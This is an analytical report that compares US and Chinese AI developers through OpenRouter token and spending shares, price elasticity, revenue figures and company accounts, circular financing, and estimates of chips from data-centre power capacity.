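The two results are compatible because some requests are far longer than others. Requests to DeepSeek's models averaged about 40,000 tokens, and requests to all other models about 24,000. OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests that week, averaging about 29,000 tokens each, up from roughly 5,600 a year earlier. The platform's token volume grew 38-fold over the year because the number of requests grew about sevenfold and their average length about fivefold.

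The model has already processed much of the text in these long requests. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that about 90% of the tokens for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash were read from its cache, at around $0.006 per million. A developer whose agents keep rereading a large codebase can therefore add a billion cached tokens to DeepSeek's count for about $6.

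Shares of spending differ greatly from shares of tokens. OpenRouter publishes spending by task, and implementation, which means writing code to a given design, accounted for 16.2% of spending in the week to 22 November. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of implementation spending, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1% and DeepSeek's most-used model 5.2%. Across the whole platform, the DeepSeek model processed about nine times as many tokens as Opus. If implementation made up the same share of each model's use, customers were paying roughly 40 times as much per token for Opus as for the DeepSeek model.

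A rough estimate for the whole platform gives a similar result. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue was running at $140 million a year in July 2026. If all of that came from the 5.5% fee, customers were spending about $49 million a week. In the DeepSeek model's best week, in November, customers would have paid only $2–3 million for its 100 trillion tokens if 90% were cache reads and the rest cost $0.14–0.27 per million, as on the earlier V4 Flash. The model processed 40% of the tokens, but that amount is only 4–7% of July's weekly spending, and would be a smaller share of November's if spending kept growing.

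This gap predates the Chinese lead. Taboga cites a study, evidently by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. In that data, closed models had about 80% of tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open models. At those prices, open models would have received about 3% of the money for about 20% of the tokens.

Spending is better evidence of capability than token volume. A customer who pays 40 times as much for Opus presumably finds it better at the job, although trust in the company or the difficulty of switching may also influence the choice. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second in spending on implementation, so not all Chinese models compete on price alone.

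### Who is missing

OpenRouter handled about 8.3 trillion tokens a day in the week beginning 20 July. That is less than 5% of China's official June count of nearly 175 trillion a day, and less than 2% of the broader figure of 500 trillion. By late November OpenRouter was handling 36 trillion a day, but China's use had presumably grown too. These percentages compare only size, because most of OpenRouter's traffic probably comes from outside China.

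OpenRouter's data leave out customers who buy directly from a developer or through a cloud company, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps. They also leave out some routing, since Sacra notes that companies such as Vercel, Cursor and Databricks now offer it too.

OpenRouter's data leave out ChatGPT and large companies' direct contracts, which lowers the US total, and most use inside China, which lowers the Chinese total. ByteDance's Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June, more than 20 times OpenRouter's volume in July, yet no ByteDance model was in OpenRouter's top ten in early December. An analyst therefore can't assume that OpenRouter's shares are biased in favour of either country, or correct them by a fixed amount.

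Demirer and colleagues also had Microsoft's records of companies using models on its Azure cloud up to June 2025, so they could compare OpenRouter with a different group of customers. Azure's model service processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, about as many as OpenRouter did in all of 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, often at start-ups, while Azure's probably include more large, established companies.

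In a typical month, more than half of the Azure companies used only one model. Most of those using several sent more than 90% of their work to one. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service designed for switching between models, so they probably adopt a cheap new model sooner and in greater numbers than large companies do. The Azure data can't show how far large companies have adopted Chinese models, because OpenAI's were the only widely used models on Azure at the time.

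OpenRouter is therefore more useful as an early sign of what cost-conscious developers are trying than as a sample of the world market.

### How use responds to price

Published estimates of how much use responds to price differ widely, so it is hard to tell how much low prices explain the rise of Chinese models. The usual measure is *elasticity*, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price. Aubakirova and colleagues compared all the models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06. Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is −1.11.

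The estimates differ because expensive models are usually better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash, yet it processed about 50% more tokens. Obviously the high price wasn't what attracted people to Claude. In a comparison across models, the attraction of quality hides the deterrent effect of price:

measured elasticity = β + γδ,

where β is the response to price at a fixed quality, γ is how much use rises with quality, and δ is how much quality rises with price, with price and use in logarithms. If β is −1.1 and γδ is 1.04, the measured elasticity is −0.06, even though customers care a lot about price.

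Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model, which keeps quality nearly fixed and δ close to zero. They used 32,539 daily observations of hosts' prices and token counts. When they controlled only for the date, the speed of the service and the maximum input length, the elasticity was −0.55. It was −1.08 when they compared hosts within each model, and −1.11 when they also controlled for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. At an elasticity of −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% serves about 12% more tokens, so its revenue hardly changes.

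The estimate of −1.11 doesn't show how much Chinese models gained from being cheap. Switching between two hosts of the same model is much easier than switching from Claude to DeepSeek. OpenRouter also favours cheaper hosts when it routes requests, so some of the measured response comes from its software rather than customers' decisions. Measuring the effect of Chinese prices would require comparing models of similar quality before and after one of them changed its price.

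Demirer and colleagues infer that total token use responds less than proportionally to price in the short run, since customers can't escape a general price rise by switching hosts. The response may be much larger over longer periods, because companies need time to find new uses for cheap tokens. Taboga sees this larger response in the growth of AI use after DeepSeek R1, when demand for chips kept rising although tokens had become cheaper. Models also improved greatly over that period, so lower prices can't explain all the growth.

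### Capability, price and openness

A rising share of tokens is poor evidence of frontier capability. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index. 刘 reported that by late November the best Chinese model was 11th, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By then, the leading Chinese models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had risen to 66%, from 48% in September. The index changed during these months, so the ranks are not exactly comparable, but capability and share clearly moved in different directions.

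Most work doesn't need the best model. At the end of 2025, 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best model scored more than 0.7. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap on Azure. The rise in the Chinese share is therefore good evidence that Chinese models became capable enough for much ordinary work, including work for American companies, but almost no evidence of how they compare on the hardest tasks.

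Aubakirova and colleagues propose user retention as a better sign of capability. They argue that people who adopt a model because it is the first to solve their problem will stay with it. About 40% of the users who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, a far larger share than among users who started later. DeepSeek's models had no such group of lasting users, although some users left and came back. But the pattern was strongest for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI sold as a small, cheap model. People therefore also seem to stay with a model for its price.

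Price explains more of the Chinese rise than capability does. The models at the top of the token rankings are mostly cheap "Flash" versions, and their developers don't seem to be selling at a loss to gain market share. UBS found that most Chinese developers had gross margins of 20–40%, according to Yicai Global.

The effect of openness is harder to isolate because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The success of Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025 suggests that openness matters less than price. That model was American and closed, but it was cheap and good at coding. Its growth cut open models' share by almost half in a few months. But competition among hosts makes open models cheaper, so the effects of openness and price can't be fully separated.

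## Revenue and company accounts

Spending on OpenRouter is better evidence about models than token counts are, and a developer's revenue includes spending by all of its customers. But companies and journalists use "revenue" for several different figures, and the largest can be more than ten times the smallest for the same month.

### Four figures from one month

*Recognised revenue*, the figure in a company's accounts, is what the company earned by delivering its service in a given period. *Run-rate revenue* is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year. *Bookings* are the value of the contracts customers sign in a period, and *backlog* is the part of those contracts the company has yet to deliver.

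Revenue figures also depend on how developers count sales through cloud partners. When Amazon sells a developer's model to its customers, the developer may count the full price (gross) or only what it receives after Amazon's cut (net).

No accounting rule defines run-rate revenue, so each company chooses its own method. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, gives Anthropic's:

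run-rate revenue = 13 × usage fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees.

In October, an imaginary developer's pay-by-use customers spend $10 million a day, which makes $310 million over the month and $280 million over the last 28 days. Subscribers pay another $50 million. A cloud company handles $100 million of the usage sales and keeps $20 million. On 31 October a new customer signs a contract to spend $600 million over three years.

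| Figure for October | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue, net | 310 + 50 − 20 | $340 million |
| Recognised revenue, gross | 310 + 50 | $360 million |
| Bookings from the new contract | Full value of the contract | $600 million |
| Run-rate revenue | 13 × 280 + 12 × 50 | $4.24 billion |

All four are honest figures, and a headline could call any of them revenue.

Fast growth widens the differences between measures of revenue. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Its recognised revenue was $67.8 billion if the third quarter is multiplied by four, but only about $35 billion over the 12 months to September. A run rate can also be far below later revenue. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, and its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion.

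Anthropic's run rate agrees with its accounts when the dates match. The company put its run rate at $47 billion in late May, and its second-quarter revenue was later reported as $11.6 billion, or $46 billion a year. The May figure is from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which also criticised Anthropic for counting revenue gross when some of its peers count it net. If half of a company's sales went through partners that kept 20%, gross revenue would be about 11% higher than net. That difference matters when comparing two close rivals, but hardly matters when one company has 40 times the revenue of the other.

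### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 in November 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Before selling them, it filed an S-1, the registration statement that US regulators require for a public share offering. The S-1 and its amendments are the most detailed accounts available for any company that mainly develops frontier models.

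The table combines figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The computing costs marked "about" are calculated from percentages and ratios in the same coverage. The quarterly figures are unaudited.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure costs | Operating profit or loss |
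|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | About $2.4 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $7.33 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | About $3.4 billion | About −$1.67 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | About $5.5 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | More than $5.0 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Operating profit is the useful measure here because most of Anthropic's much larger net losses, $42 billion in 2025 and $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, came from an accounting charge. Investors held notes that could turn into Anthropic shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules made Anthropic record that increase as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026.

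Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It also spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than long-term ones.

The accounts also give some idea of how Anthropic divided its computing between customers and research, which outsiders can't learn from a capex total. Computing and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, or about $9.0 billion. Providing the service that customers paid for cost $2.4 billion, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. So at least $6.6 billion, nearly three-quarters of the computing bill,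 went on other things, presumably mostly research and training. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but this is more than the whole computing bill. It is probably all research spending, including staff.)

Those numbers also imply that Anthropic spent about 15 cents per dollar of sales on providing the service, down from almost 90 cents a year earlier. Outsiders could not have worked that out from its API prices.

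### OpenAI and the Chinese developers

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. That was more than twice Anthropic's run rate at the time. But the figure is OpenAI's own statement rather than an entry in a set of accounts, and OpenAI may treat sales through cloud partners differently from Anthropic.

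A large shareholder's accounts can reveal something about a private company's losses. Microsoft has to include its share of OpenAI's results in its own, which reduced its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. Microsoft owned roughly 27–33% of OpenAI around that time, so OpenAI lost something like $10–12 billion that quarter.

Chinese developers' revenues are far smaller. Gordon gives the 2025 results of the two that listed in Hong Kong. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had revenue of 724 million yuan ($105 million), up 132%, and lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million). Its research spending rose 45%. MiniMax had revenue of $79 million, up 159%, and an adjusted net loss of $250 million. About 70% of MiniMax's revenue came from outside China.

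A large loss relative to revenue is normal for a developer at Z.ai's stage and is little evidence of whether its models are good. Z.ai's loss was 6.5 times its revenue. Anthropic's operating loss in 2024 was nearly eight times its revenue, and two years later Anthropic was close to breaking even.

Total spending is more informative. A company's revenue plus its losses roughly equals what it spent, which for Z.ai was about $785 million. Anthropic spent more than nine times that on computing alone in 2025.

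Moonshot and DeepSeek have not published accounts. CnTechPost reported in 2026 that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, a kind of run rate, had passed $100 million after its K2.5 model came out. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year in the first quarter of 2026. Yet Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, was only about five months behind the US frontier when it was released in July.

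The best available figure for DeepSeek's revenue is an upper limit of about $205 million a year, based on the $562,027 that one day's traffic in early 2025 would have earned at R1's full prices. No comparable figure is available for 2026.

### What a prospectus adds

Reuters, which saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, reported that two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue, according to Dina. That would be about $1.1 billion. Some of the early growth therefore depended on decisions at two companies, so the revenue total is weaker evidence of broad demand than it appears. Anthropic's press statements about its run rate did not reveal who its customers were or how firmly it could count on them.

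Demand for Anthropic's products had become much broader by September 2026. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from just over 950 a year earlier, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Anthropic also reported *net revenue retention* of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before.

Usage fees from businesses made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many contracts let the customer cut back or stop with little or no notice. Anthropic's backlog, the revenue under contract but not yet earned, was $10.8 billion in June, less than it earned in the following three months.

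Anthropic's own obligations are much firmer. By early November, it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, equal to 11 years of revenue at October's run rate. If it uses less of Google's cloud than it promised, it must pay Google the difference.

The filing also made it possible to check earlier leaks. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written before the public filing, cited a reported $4.8 billion in first-quarter revenue, against $4.73 billion in the accounts. Mowshowitz cited a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% adjusted operating margin for the third quarter. That revenue figure was about 1% too low, but the margin in the amended filing was 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. These comparisons cover only one company, but they suggest that leaked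 revenue figures are more reliable than leaked profits, which depend on what the source leaves out.

Even a prospectus is incomplete. Anthropic redacted the prices it pays for chips and the revenue targets in its financing agreements. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's partners and counted 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but the relationship appears only in Akamai's filings.

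Hong Kong's accounting standards also require listed companies to disclose government grants, so Z.ai's and MiniMax's reports are a better source on state support than anything Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes.

### Circular financing

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors or lenders. In *circular financing*, a supplier funds a customer, which uses the money to buy from the supplier.

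Suppose that a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the cloud company's services. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, but it has in effect exchanged computing time for shares in the developer, and no outside customer has paid anything yet. Its investors still see strong demand for AI computing, and it may build more data centres to meet it.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash for rent on chips. Anthropic can't take any of the money in cash. Interest is normally 9% a year and is added to the debt instead of being paid, so $1 billion of rent would become about $1.56 billion of debt after five years. Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic money that depends on milestones,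 and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue.

Anthropic's spending commitments affect its suppliers' accounts. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) calls this a firm floor under those companies' backlogs. Using total cloud backlogs to measure demand for AI therefore partly counts one customer's promises, which it can keep only if its revenue continues to grow. Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 also included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from the increased value of its stake in Anthropic.

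Circular financing doesn't directly inflate the developer's revenue, which comes from selling models. It would if the investor also bought those models, or if the developer's customers were start-ups spending the same investor's money. The two unnamed customers make this hard to rule out for Anthropic in 2025.

Comparing a developer's computing bill with its revenue is a simple test of how much its purchases depend on suppliers' money. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and had $4.6 billion in revenue, so investors or lenders must have paid for at least $2.7 billion of the computing. In the first half of 2026 it spent about $9.0 billion and had $16.3 billion in revenue, which could have covered the whole bill. On this evidence, the purchases depended much less on suppliers' money in 2026 than in 2025. The $895 billion of commitments could reverse that if growth slows.

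Something similar may happen in China, where Alibaba has invested in Moonshot and also sells cloud computing. Outsiders can't apply the same test because they don't have Moonshot's accounts.

Suppliers also have good reasons to make these deals, which secure them a large customer and give the developer chips it couldn't otherwise afford. The chips can train models regardless of who paid for them. Circular financing therefore weakens a supplier's revenue as evidence of final demand, but doesn't weaken it much as evidence of computing capacity.

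### The case for revenue as evidence of capability

Revenue is much harder to inflate than a token count or an OpenRouter ranking. A company can add $1 billion to its recognised revenue only if somebody pays it $1 billion, and inventing the payment risks prosecution. Customers who can leave at any time but spend nine times as much as a year earlier presumably find the models useful.

Revenue also seems to respond when a developer's models fall behind. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when the practical quality of its models compared poorly with that of rivals' models, including OpenAI's. Growth then picked up, and the run rate rose 14% in October.

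But the slowdown has other possible explanations. Anthropic lost about $600 million of third-quarter revenue to price cuts and discounts. Adding that back raises the quarter's growth only to 52%, so price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Some people blamed seasonal patterns, since businesses use less AI in the summer. Anthropic was also buying expensive computing at short notice, which suggests that it was short of capacity and may have lost revenue from requests it couldn't serve. Model quality probably mattered, but one quarter isn't enough to separate its effect from the others.

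### Why revenue and capability diverge

Revenue is weaker evidence of AI capability when comparing developers in different countries. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, while Chinese developers have to overcome security worries to sell to US companies, so each side's revenue depends on which markets it can reach. Chinese businesses can also buy tokens for a small fraction of the price of US models, so a Chinese developer can serve many customers and still earn very little.

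Google and ByteDance can put a model into products that already have hundreds of millions of users, and earn money from it through advertising or subscriptions without reporting any model revenue. A national total that includes only specialist developers' revenue misses these companies. In China, such a total probably leaves out much of the AI business, because ByteDance and Alibaba are much larger than Z.ai and MiniMax.

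Revenue is least reliable as a measure of capability when a model's weights are open, because other companies can earn money from the model. Gordon reported that the US coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 service on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first didn't mention it. Customers' payments for Composer 2 counted as an American company's revenue, although much of the capability they were buying came from Moonshot in Beijing. Meta also used Alibaba's Qwen to help train its Muse Spark model. An analyst who judged capability by revenue would give Moonshot and Alibaba little or no credit for either product.

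### A 44-fold gap and a seven-month gap

In 2025 Anthropic's revenue was 44 times Z.ai's and 58 times MiniMax's. Chinese models were only about seven months behind in capability, on Epoch AI's long-run average. To compare the two gaps, we can also express the revenue gap in months by finding when the leader's revenue was at the follower's level.

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. If it grew at a steady percentage rate between those years, it passed Z.ai's 2025 level about 19 months before Z.ai reached it, and MiniMax's about 20 months before MiniMax did. The revenue lag was therefore nearly three times the capability lag, a much smaller difference than the ratio of 44 suggests. That ratio is so large because Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year.

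Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025. A company that followed the same path seven months later would have had about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, since 12 to the power of 7/12 is 4.3. A seven-month delay in capability can therefore account for a roughly fourfold gap. The remaining factor of ten must have other causes, such as lower prices, difficulty reaching rich markets, open weights or a shortage of chips to serve customers.

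This is a rough estimate, and the choice of companies probably exaggerates the gap. Anthropic grew unusually fast, and Z.ai was not always China's best developer. A fair national ratio would also include OpenAI and Google for the United States and ByteDance and Alibaba for China, but Google, ByteDance and Alibaba don't report their model revenue separately. Even if the true ratio were half as large, most of it would still have little to do with how good the models were.

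## Electricity supply and data-centre power

A shortage of chips may be one reason Chinese developers earn so much less than US ones. Outsiders can use data on electricity to estimate how many chips a company or country can run, even when it publishes no accounts, because AI chips need a lot of power and large data centres are hard to hide.

### From gigawatts to chips

Only part of the electricity that enters a data centre reaches the AI chips. The rest runs other parts of the servers, the network switches and the cooling, or turns into waste heat in the power equipment. The conversion is

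number of chips = facility power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead × PUE).

Facility power is the most that the whole site can draw. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, and that all the computing equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers. It also estimates that the whole site needs 1.4 times the power of its computing equipment at peak, a ratio called *power usage effectiveness* (PUE). By these estimates, the site needs 2.44 times the power of its AI chips, so about 41% of the power reaches them.

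A GB200 chip draws up to about 1,200 watts and needs about 2,930 watts of facility power. One gigawatt (a billion watts) can therefore run about 342,000 of these chips, which have the computing power of about 860,000 H100s. A rack of 72 chips in Nvidia's current hardware draws 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). Epoch AI's ratio gives the same figure per chip.

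Companies often announce power in gigawatts without saying whether the figure covers the whole site or only the computing equipment (*IT power*). The table shows how much this difference matters, and how much depends on the chip.

| What the gigawatt covers | Chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power only | GB200 | 478,000 | 1.21 million |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.2 | GB200 | 399,000 | 1.01 million |
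| Whole site, PUE of 1.4 | GB200 | 342,000 | 860,000 |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.4 | H100 | 561,000 | 561,000 |
| Whole site, PUE of 1.4 | Imaginary chip as fast as an H100 that draws twice the power | 280,000 | 280,000 |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, which tend to have more efficient buildings, and 1.4 for other companies. The H100 row multiplies the chip's 700-watt rating, from MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), by an overhead factor of 1.82, from Epoch AI's *Estimation*, to account for everything else in the server.

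Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That much power would run about 1.5 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s, and Epoch AI assumes a mixture of chips. It also assumes that OpenAI meant IT power, which is what the industry usually quotes. If OpenAI meant facility power, the estimate falls by up to 30%, to about 1.2 million. The 1.7 million figure is more likely, since it is close to a separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud bill. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add another 25%.

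At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 9.5 times as much power capacity as two years earlier but about 17 times as much computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. Growth in gigawatts therefore understates growth in computing capacity for a company with access to the newest chips.

For the same reason, a gigawatt in China probably supports less computing than a gigawatt in the United States. US companies can fill a new site with Nvidia's latest systems, while export controls push Chinese companies towards domestic chips and older Nvidia ones. If the imaginary chip in the table were typical of a new Chinese site, the site would have about a third of the computing power of a US site filled with GB200s. The real ratio is hard to work out, partly because Epoch AI could not find power ratings for some Chinese chips.

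### National capacity and how much of it is for AI

The United States had 52 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and China had 28, according to IEA figures that Moody's cited and Crowdfund Insider reported. The IEA expects the United States to have 100 gigawatts and China 67 by 2030. The US lead would grow from 24 to 33 gigawatts, but the ratio of US to Chinese capacity would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

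These totals include data centres that store files, stream video and run banks' software. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts at full power, including cooling. It also estimates that 72% of computing is in the United States and 10% is in China. If power is divided the same way, AI chips would need about 22 gigawatts in the United States and 3 in China, or roughly 40% of US data-centre capacity and 11% of China's. The 11% for China would rise to about 20% if its chips need twice as much power for the same work.

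This calculation is rough, and some of the chips sold by then were not yet running. But most of China's data-centre capacity was evidently not running AI chips, which explains how the United States can have less than twice China's data-centre capacity but about seven times its AI computing power.

Capacity is also different from electricity used. A one-gigawatt site running flat out all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), and real sites use less:

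electricity per year in TWh = capacity in gigawatts × 8.76 × utilisation.

According to the IEA, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, found that the hyperscale sites it studied used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity, and smaller shared sites 57%. National averages can be lower still, because operators fill new buildings gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* cites an IEA projection that US data centres will use 425 TWh in 2030. That is an average of 49 gigawatts, about half of the 100 gigawatts of capacity forecast for that year.

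The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030. Total use grew by 17% in 2025, while use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The IEA expects AI-focused sites to use about 465 TWh in 2030, roughly three times their 2025 use, which was therefore probably about 150 TWh. That is an average of 17 gigawatts, well below the 30 gigawatts in Epoch AI's estimate. The two figures are compatible, because chips sold late in the year had little time to use electricity and few chips run at full power all the time.

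### From a grid request to a running site

Many of the gigawatt figures in headlines are for data centres that don't exist yet. A project usually leaves evidence at several stages, and the evidence from later stages is much stronger.

| Stage | What it proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Grid request | Someone wants the option of connecting a site | Whether there is a customer or any money |
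| Power contract | A buyer has promised to pay for electricity, often with conditions | Where and when data centres will use the power |
| Turbine or reactor order | A buyer has committed money or signed a conditional deal | Delivery, which may be years away |
| Construction permit | The authorities will allow a particular project | Whether and when the company will build it |
| Energised site | Electricity reaches the buildings | How many chips are inside, and who uses them |

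Requests to connect to the grid are the weakest evidence. In Texas, requests from large users of electricity rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026, according to the IEA. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the requests in December 2024. The highest total demand ever recorded on the Texas grid is 85 gigawatts.

Some of these requests are duplicates. Suppose an AI company wants a one-gigawatt data centre and invites three developers to compete for the work. If each developer applies to connect at two sites, the queue grows by six gigawatts, although at most one gigawatt will be built. Other requests are speculative. A landowner with no customer may apply because a place in the queue makes the land more valuable, and applying costs very little compared with building a data centre. Grid operators are responding with larger deposits and stricter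 tests of whether a project is ready.

Chip supply also makes the Texas total implausible as a near-term forecast. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the world can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027, or about 40 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. If three-quarters of the Texas queue is still for data centres, and all of those are for AI, filling them would take more than four years of the world's supply of this memory.

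A power contract is better evidence because the buyer has agreed to pay, but the electricity may come from a wind farm far from the data centre. Some contracts also add no new supply. For example, Amazon's agreement to buy up to 1.92 gigawatts from an existing nuclear plant in Pennsylvania mostly changes who gets the plant's electricity.

Gas turbine orders are financial commitments, but they are hard to link to AI. US buyers ordered about 54 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2025, and the IEA could trace only about 10% directly to data centres. Another 24 gigawatts went to states where data centres use a lot of power or are growing quickly, so AI may have influenced some of those orders. The IEA calculates that a one-gigawatt data centre relying on its own turbines needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of them, including spares, so the 5.4 gigawatts it traced would support only about 3 to 4 gigawatts of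 data centres. Buyers may wait five years or more for delivery, which encourages them to order early.

Deals for small modular reactors, a new and compact kind of nuclear plant, are even further from powering any computing. They grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts in 2026, but the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes them as "conditional offtake agreements", in which the buyer agrees to take the electricity if certain conditions are met. The first commercial plants should start running around 2030.

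### How many announced projects get built

The rate at which planned capacity enters construction is best measured for on-site power plants at data centres, nearly all in the United States. The IEA used satellite images to follow 63 planned plants totalling 50 gigawatts. In February 2025, construction had not started on nearly 90% of that capacity. A year later the figure was 75%, so work had begun on about one-sixth of the capacity that had not been started. The completed share stayed at about 5%.

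One year is too short to show how many of these plants will be finished. But the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power to be running at data centres by 2030, which is at most about a quarter of the more than 100 gigawatts planned.

There is less evidence about whole data centres. According to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, EPRI forecasts US demand from existing and announced projects, using completion rates that are assumed rather than measured. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures cited by the IEA. The IEA also reports that China cancelled a large number of data-centre projects after senior officials, including the president, warned against overinvestment. Announced totals are therefore unreliable for both countries, and it isn't clear which country's are worse.

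### What outsiders can see in each country

Data-centre power is unusually easy to study in the United States. Data centres normally have diesel generators for emergencies, and the owner needs a permit because the generators pollute the air. Many local governments put the applications online. A permit can show the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes building plans. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so generator capacity can indicate how much power the site uses, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup. Tax agreements, grid operators' reports and company filings provide further evidence.

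China's state-owned companies buy much of their equipment through public tenders, which can list the type and quantity of servers, but private companies such as ByteDance don't have to publish their tenders. The government also publishes national statistics. The IEA notes that it had registered 42 computing clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. That means at least 420,000 chips in total, but the count doesn't measure how powerful they are.

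Chinese electricity statistics are a useful check on claims about growth. For example, electricity use by internet data services rose by just over 40%, which is compatible with the reported 177% rise in AI computing capacity if AI initially used only a small part of that electricity. If AI's initial share was a fifth and its electricity use grew as fast as its capacity, AI alone would have raised the total by 35%.

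Satellite images help in both countries because they don't depend on what a company or government chooses to publish. Analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use.

At a Google building in Nebraska, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Results are usually less precise. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for a site's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another, and so estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft data centre, far too much for the size of the building.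 The method doesn't work on some Amazon buildings because they have no visible fans.

An image of a data centre can't show which chips are inside or who is renting them. In the United States, analysts can often infer the chips from the site's owner and opening date. This is harder in China, where a site might use Nvidia chips, domestic chips or both. Even when analysts can estimate a Chinese site's power equally well, their estimate of its computing capacity is less certain.

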